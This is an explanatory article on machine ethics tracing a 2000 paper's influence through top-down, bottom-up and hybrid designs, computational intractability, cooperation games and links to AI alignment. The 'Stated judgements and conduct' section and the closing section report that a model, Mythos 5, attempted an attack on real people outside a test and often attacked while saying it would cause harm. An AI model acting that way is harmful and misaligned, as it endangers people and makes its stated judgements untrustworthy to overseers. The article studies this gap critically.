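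Almost half the papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the stated justification had produced the verdict. A bed-allocation program that favours the youngest patient could therefore score well by giving an excellent medical rationale for each decision. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) belongs to a newer line of work on whether models notice what is morally relevant, which is a different ability from acting on it.

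### Stated judgements and conduct

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attempted an attack on real people outside a cybersecurity test. The attempt caused no real-world harm. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The report also found that models from other companies behaved similarly.

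Anyone who judged Mythos 5 by its answers alone would have missed this. The experiments with human judges described above all compared written answers to moral questions, so the 2000 paper's proposal to compare records of what humans and machines have done has not yet been properly tested.

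## Top-down and bottom-up ways of building a moral machine

Researchers now sort ways of building a moral machine into three groups. In a top-down approach, programmers write an explicit ethical theory or set of rules into the machine. In a bottom-up approach, moral behaviour arises through learning, development or simulated evolution, without starting from a stated theory. A hybrid approach combines explicit principles with learned dispositions.

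The names "top-down", "bottom-up" and "hybrid" seem to be newer than the 2000 paper, whose abstract mentions only different types of approach. Allen recalled that his original question, whether a computer could carry out Kant's or Bentham's theory, "became" the top-down approach in his later book with Wendell Wallach of Yale University. The labels were in print before that book, in the title of a 2005 paper by Allen, Iva Smit and Wallach. But the 2000 paper had already drawn on material for both main approaches, including a proposal for Kantian computers and experiments with simulated agents.

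### Rules that conflict and consequences without end

A top-down design is attractive because anyone can see which values the designers gave the machine. If a program refuses a patient a bed, a doctor can look up the rule it applied.

Problems arise when the rules are applied to real cases. Allen and colleagues complained in 2006 that philosophers' principles often give incompatible recommendations or none. For example, a hospital program might have to follow two rules, never to deceive patients and never to distress them needlessly. The rules may conflict when a frightened patient asks about a poor prognosis, and neither helps the program choose between two equally sick people who need the last bed.

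Engineers can make a rule a hard constraint, which the program never breaks, or a soft one, which can give way to other goals. Soft constraints prevent deadlock, but someone has to decide how much each rule weighs, because the rules don't include weights. Allen and colleagues expected this method to produce a "bounded morality", which works as long as every situation fits the constraints the designers predicted.

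Utilitarianism avoids conflicts between rules by measuring everything on one scale, but it is difficult to apply because it requires so much calculation. Allen and colleagues cited the 2000 paper for the point that key ethical principles appear to be computationally intractable, because the consequences of any action are essentially limitless.

Suppose that, after the program allocates a bed, the situation on the ward can develop in 10 ways each day. Looking one day ahead means evaluating 10 possible histories, two days means 100, and 12 days means 10¹², or a trillion. A computer that evaluates a million histories a second would need about 11.6 days, so the 12 days would be nearly over before it finished. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in about 17 minutes. But if it ran for 11.6 days, it could look only three days further ahead, because each extra day multiplies the work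 by 10.

Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, used computer science to study this problem in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), which became part of his doctoral thesis. He analysed decision problems drawn from consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, and concluded that nearly all of them are intractable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, *n*. Doubling *n* squares a running time of 10ⁿ steps but only quadruples a polynomial one of *n*² steps.

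This is a serious obstacle to finding the best action in every case, but a program may not need the best action. It could pick 10,000 of the trillion histories at random and average their values to get a fair idea of how an allocation usually turns out. However, sampling overlooks rare disasters. If one history in a million ends in catastrophe and all are equally likely, 10,000 samples will miss every such history about 99% of the time. Intractability is therefore a strong objection to a morally perfect machine, which is how the 2000 abstract uses it, but a much weaker objection to a useful one.

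### A Kantian computer

A Kantian machine still needs to do a lot of computation, even though it does not add up consequences. To discover that false promises would fail if everyone made them, it needs a model of how lenders would respond. Allen thought there was not enough time in the world to compute all the consequences of an action, "actual or logical", even with perfect information.

Allen, Varner and Zinser cited Coleman's proposal that computers might be moral persons in Kant's sense. *Coleman’s Kantian Computers*, a critique, traces the proposal to Kant's distinction between acting in accord with the moral law and acting from it. A shopkeeper who gives correct change to keep his customers acts only in accord with it. Coleman asked how a computer might fit into Kant's two realms, the sensible one that we perceive and the intelligible one that we can only think about. According to the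 critique, she cannot simply mean that people consider computers when they deliberate, since people also consider dogs and trees without calling them moral persons.

If acting from the law requires more than running the right procedure, a machine could apply Kant's test to every maxim without a mistake and still not be a Kantian moral agent, however fast its hardware.

### What intractability means for people

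People cannot evaluate a trillion histories either. Allen and colleagues asked how an ethical theory can guide people if nobody can program it into a computer. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, answers that a theory should set only problems its followers have the resources to solve.

A utilitarian can reply that the theory defines which act is right but does not tell anyone to decide by calculating. A doctor might do more good by following simple rules that usually lead to good results. Stenseke illustrates this with a fable about a robot called Benthamizer, which is still calculating consequences when a fire breaks out in the town square. Its makers improve it by letting it follow rules, although it then misses some opportunities that its long calculations would have found. The reply is a good one, but it leaves the people who choose the rules with much of the difficulty, including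 the conflicts that utilitarianism was supposed to remove.

### Cooperation without a moral theory

Simulated games offered a way to produce something like morality without programming a moral theory. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson described "moral robots", programs that did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. He used them to argue that morality can be rational and that people make it rather than discover it.

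In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Danielson built on the work of the philosopher David Gauthier. *Game Theory and Artificial Intelligence* (1993) explains Gauthier's two types of player. A straightforward maximiser always goes for the largest immediate gain, while a constrained maximiser cooperates only if the other player does too. If half the population is of each type and everyone can tell them apart, constrained players score 3 against each other and 1 against the rest, for an average of 2. Straightforward players score 1 against everyone.

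This advantage depends on spotting cheats. If a straightforward player can pass as a constrained one with probability *q*, the constrained players' average falls to 2 − 0.5*q*, while the straightforward players' average rises to 1 + 2*q*. Straightforward players therefore do better when *q* is above 0.4. Danielson went beyond Gauthier by promoting communication, testing and the copying of principles. Testing matters because it can help keep *q* below that threshold.

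The 2000 paper also cited research on the evolution of cooperation. When players meet repeatedly, a player that cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move gains a great deal from other cooperators and loses to a constant defector only in the first round. If successful strategies leave more copies of themselves, cooperation can spread through a population of self-interested players even though no programmer has written a rule favouring it.

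Cooperation of this kind is only part of morality. These players cooperate with those who can help them in return or retaliate, and an unconscious patient can do neither. A bed-allocation program that learned morality from such games would have no reason to treat that patient well.

Wallach (2007) pointed out that evolving any complex agent inside a computer is also difficult in practice. Even a modest hospital program has to interpret medical records, which is harder than choosing between the two moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

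### Learning from experience

Evolution is one bottom-up method. Wallach also counted methods inspired by developmental psychology and theories of learning, and even an engineer adjusting a system until it achieves some goal. Allen thought their main strength was the ability to respond to new situations on limited information, which avoids much of the intractable calculation. For example, an experienced nurse who notices that a patient is frightened can sit down beside them without first calculating the consequences.

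Allen and colleagues thought that a developmental approach, modelled on how children acquire morality, might be the most workable route. They also recognised that childhood does not reliably produce moral adults, so similar training might not reliably produce moral machines. Unlike parents, programmers can train many versions of a system, test them all and discard the bad ones, although this only helps if the tests catch the faults.

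A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its examples, which is one way a hospital program might come to favour the youngest patient. In Stenseke's fable, a robot called AristoMatic tries to learn courage by copying a group of thrill-seekers and rushes into a burning building without equipment.

An inspector cannot find such a mistake by reading the system's rules, because nobody wrote any. Allen acknowledged that it is often unclear why a sufficiently complex learning system produced a particular result. Bottom-up design therefore replaces the top-down problem of calculation with a problem of inspection, which is worse for a hospital that has to explain its decisions to patients' families.

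### The hybrid answer

Allen wanted to combine the top-down and bottom-up approaches. Training would give a robot sound immediate reactions. A slower process would then check the results against explicit principles, and the robot would retrain its reactions or revise its principles if something had gone wrong. He called this a virtue-based approach because it partly resembles Aristotle's ethics.

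Allen's example was the rule "never borrow a tool without asking". The rule is usually good, but a robot should be able to recognise when it may, or even must, break it, such as when someone is trapped upstairs and the nearest ladder belongs to an absent neighbour. Allen thought that learned sensitivity to context would handle such exceptions better than a longer list of rules.

Ronald Arkin's design for autonomous weapons has a similar structure. Its Ethical Governor checks an action immediately before the weapon takes it. Allen said his proposal was closer to another component, the "ethical adaptor", which updates the system's constraints after a violation. The main difference is that Arkin treats the laws of war as known and fixed, while Allen would allow a system to reconsider its principles.

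Arkin's restriction seems wise for weapons. A machine that can revise its own principles can make them worse, and a later review would not help anyone it had already harmed. A hospital could reduce the danger by requiring its ethics committee to approve each change, though this would make the machine less independent. Allen thought this kind of self-revision was a very hard problem, and perhaps the point at which the project became science fiction.

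He and Wallach also distinguished two levels of morality a machine can reach, whichever approach its designer uses. A machine has *operational morality* when its designers and programmers have largely decided what counts as acceptable behaviour, as with a cash machine that pays out the correct sum. It has *functional morality* when it has some built-in capacity for moral reasoning or decision making, even if that capacity falls well short of a human's.

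Allen and Wallach placed machines along two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. Functional morality requires both, though Allen did not intend a sharp boundary. Ethical sensitivity includes noticing how people feel. A robot that makes someone angry or sad should reconsider what it did, but it need not always change course, because a good decision can also upset people. In 2010 Allen saw machines gaining autonomy while relatively few researchers worked on their ethical sensitivity.

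### What machine ethics took from the paper

The 2000 paper reached later researchers largely through Allen's other work. *Why Machine Ethics?* took from it both the moral Turing test and the argument about intractability. Wallach and Allen then published *Moral Machines* with Oxford University Press in 2009, and Allen lists Korean and Chinese translations from 2015 and 2017. The book's practical question was how to morally improve the machines that engineers were already building. Varner and Zinser did not co-author either work.

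The three-way classification has been the most widely used. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues called it the most influential such scheme and credited it to the 2005 paper. They applied it to 49 papers that described ethical machines in enough detail to be built. Their table lists 30 top-down entries, 13 hybrid and 7 bottom-up. The total is 50 because one paper describes two programs: Jeremy, which is top-down and consequentialist, and W.D., a hybrid based on duties.

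So 20 years after the 2000 paper warned of the limits of computing an ethical theory, most of these designers were still working from the top down. Tolmeijer and colleagues were surprised to find so few systems that combined several ethical theories, given earlier calls for them. However, their selection rules make bottom-up work look rarer than it was, because they excluded simulations that only observe how ethics emerges. That would rule out much of the research on the evolution of cooperation. The survey also predates the wide use of large language models.

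The classification is less tidy than it looks from the counts, because Tolmeijer and colleagues classed programs that compare a new case with stored ones as top-down, although such programs may not apply any general theory. More worryingly, over half of the papers evaluated the machine only informally or not at all. Researchers had adopted the labels from Allen's later work much more readily than the test demanded in the 2000 paper.

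Michael and Susan Anderson were an exception. According to a CogSci Summaries summary of their 2007 article, the comparative test is the last step of their method for building ethical machines. One of their systems, EthEl, decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to report to an overseer.

Haas cites the 2000 paper and, in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, proposes using reinforcement learning to build systems that could pass the test. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Haas gives the example of an agent in a simple grid-like world that learns to trade off profit against fair dealing.

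The method is bottom-up, but the designer still makes a moral choice in setting the reward, much as a top-down programmer would. Suppose an agent can keep all of $10 or split it evenly with a partner. Its reward is its own money minus *w* times the gap between the two shares, so the designer decides how much fairness is worth by choosing *w*. Keeping everything earns 10 − 10*w* and sharing earns 5, so the agent learns to share only if *w* is greater than 0.5.

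The 2000 paper's influence also extends to virtue ethics. *Artificial Moral Cognition*, by Howard and Muntean, cites it along with the 2005 paper and *Moral Machines*. Stenseke's *Artificial virtuous agents* (2021) then used Howard and Muntean's theory of "moral functionalism", which focuses on what moral capacities do, as part of a design for machines that learn virtues through artificial neural networks. Stenseke argued that a machine's virtues should suit its job, so a care robot and a self-driving car would need different ones. He later tried the approach in a simulated world of game-theory dilemmas.

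Stenseke's 2025 thesis recommends developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices they will join. Its introductory chapters credit the top-down and bottom-up distinction to the 2005 paper and do not cite the 2000 paper, so any influence the 2000 paper had on them is indirect.

### Links to AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what their developers, users or humanity intend or value. It shares a subject with machine ethics, but there is much less evidence that the 2000 paper influenced alignment work.

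The closest documented link is *Which consequentialism?* (2009), in which Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton responded to later work by Wallach, Allen and Smit. They argued that "consequentialism" names a large family of theories with many "free variables", and that people's intuitions conflict over the best values for these variables. One such choice is whether to maximise the total or the average well-being of a population. A designer who decides to build a utilitarian machine therefore still has most of the specification to write. They also considered the special problems of giving such a theory to a machine of human-level ability, which is much closer to the concerns of alignment researchers than a hospital program is.

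Allen knew the early alignment literature and doubted parts of it. In 2006 he and his colleagues dismissed the idea that advanced robots would enslave or exterminate humanity. In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), he was sceptical of the Singularity, the idea that superhuman machine intelligence will suddenly overtake our own, and wrote that "friendly A.I." would require considerable scientific progress on several fronts. The following year he published a commentary on Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on friendly A.I. This shows contact between the two fields, but not that alignment researchers adopted his ideas. Tolmeijer and colleagues left "Friendly AI" out of their search terms, saying that it described theoretical approaches.

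Current language models nevertheless resemble the hybrid design. They first learn bottom-up from enormous amounts of human writing, and some developers then train them on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such principles, and the developers train it further on the results. Stenseke's thesis cites both the paper that introduced this method and the 2005 paper on the three approaches, but the resemblance alone is no evidence that one led to the other.

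The match is also incomplete. In a top-down program, the rule an inspector reads is the rule the program applies. Written principles shape a language model during training, but what the model does afterwards depends on what it learned from them. Its conduct can diverge far from its stated principles, as when Mythos 5 attacked in situations where it said that attacking would harm real people. An inspector who reads a model's constitution learns what its developers wanted, but still has to examine the model's behaviour to find out whether they got it.
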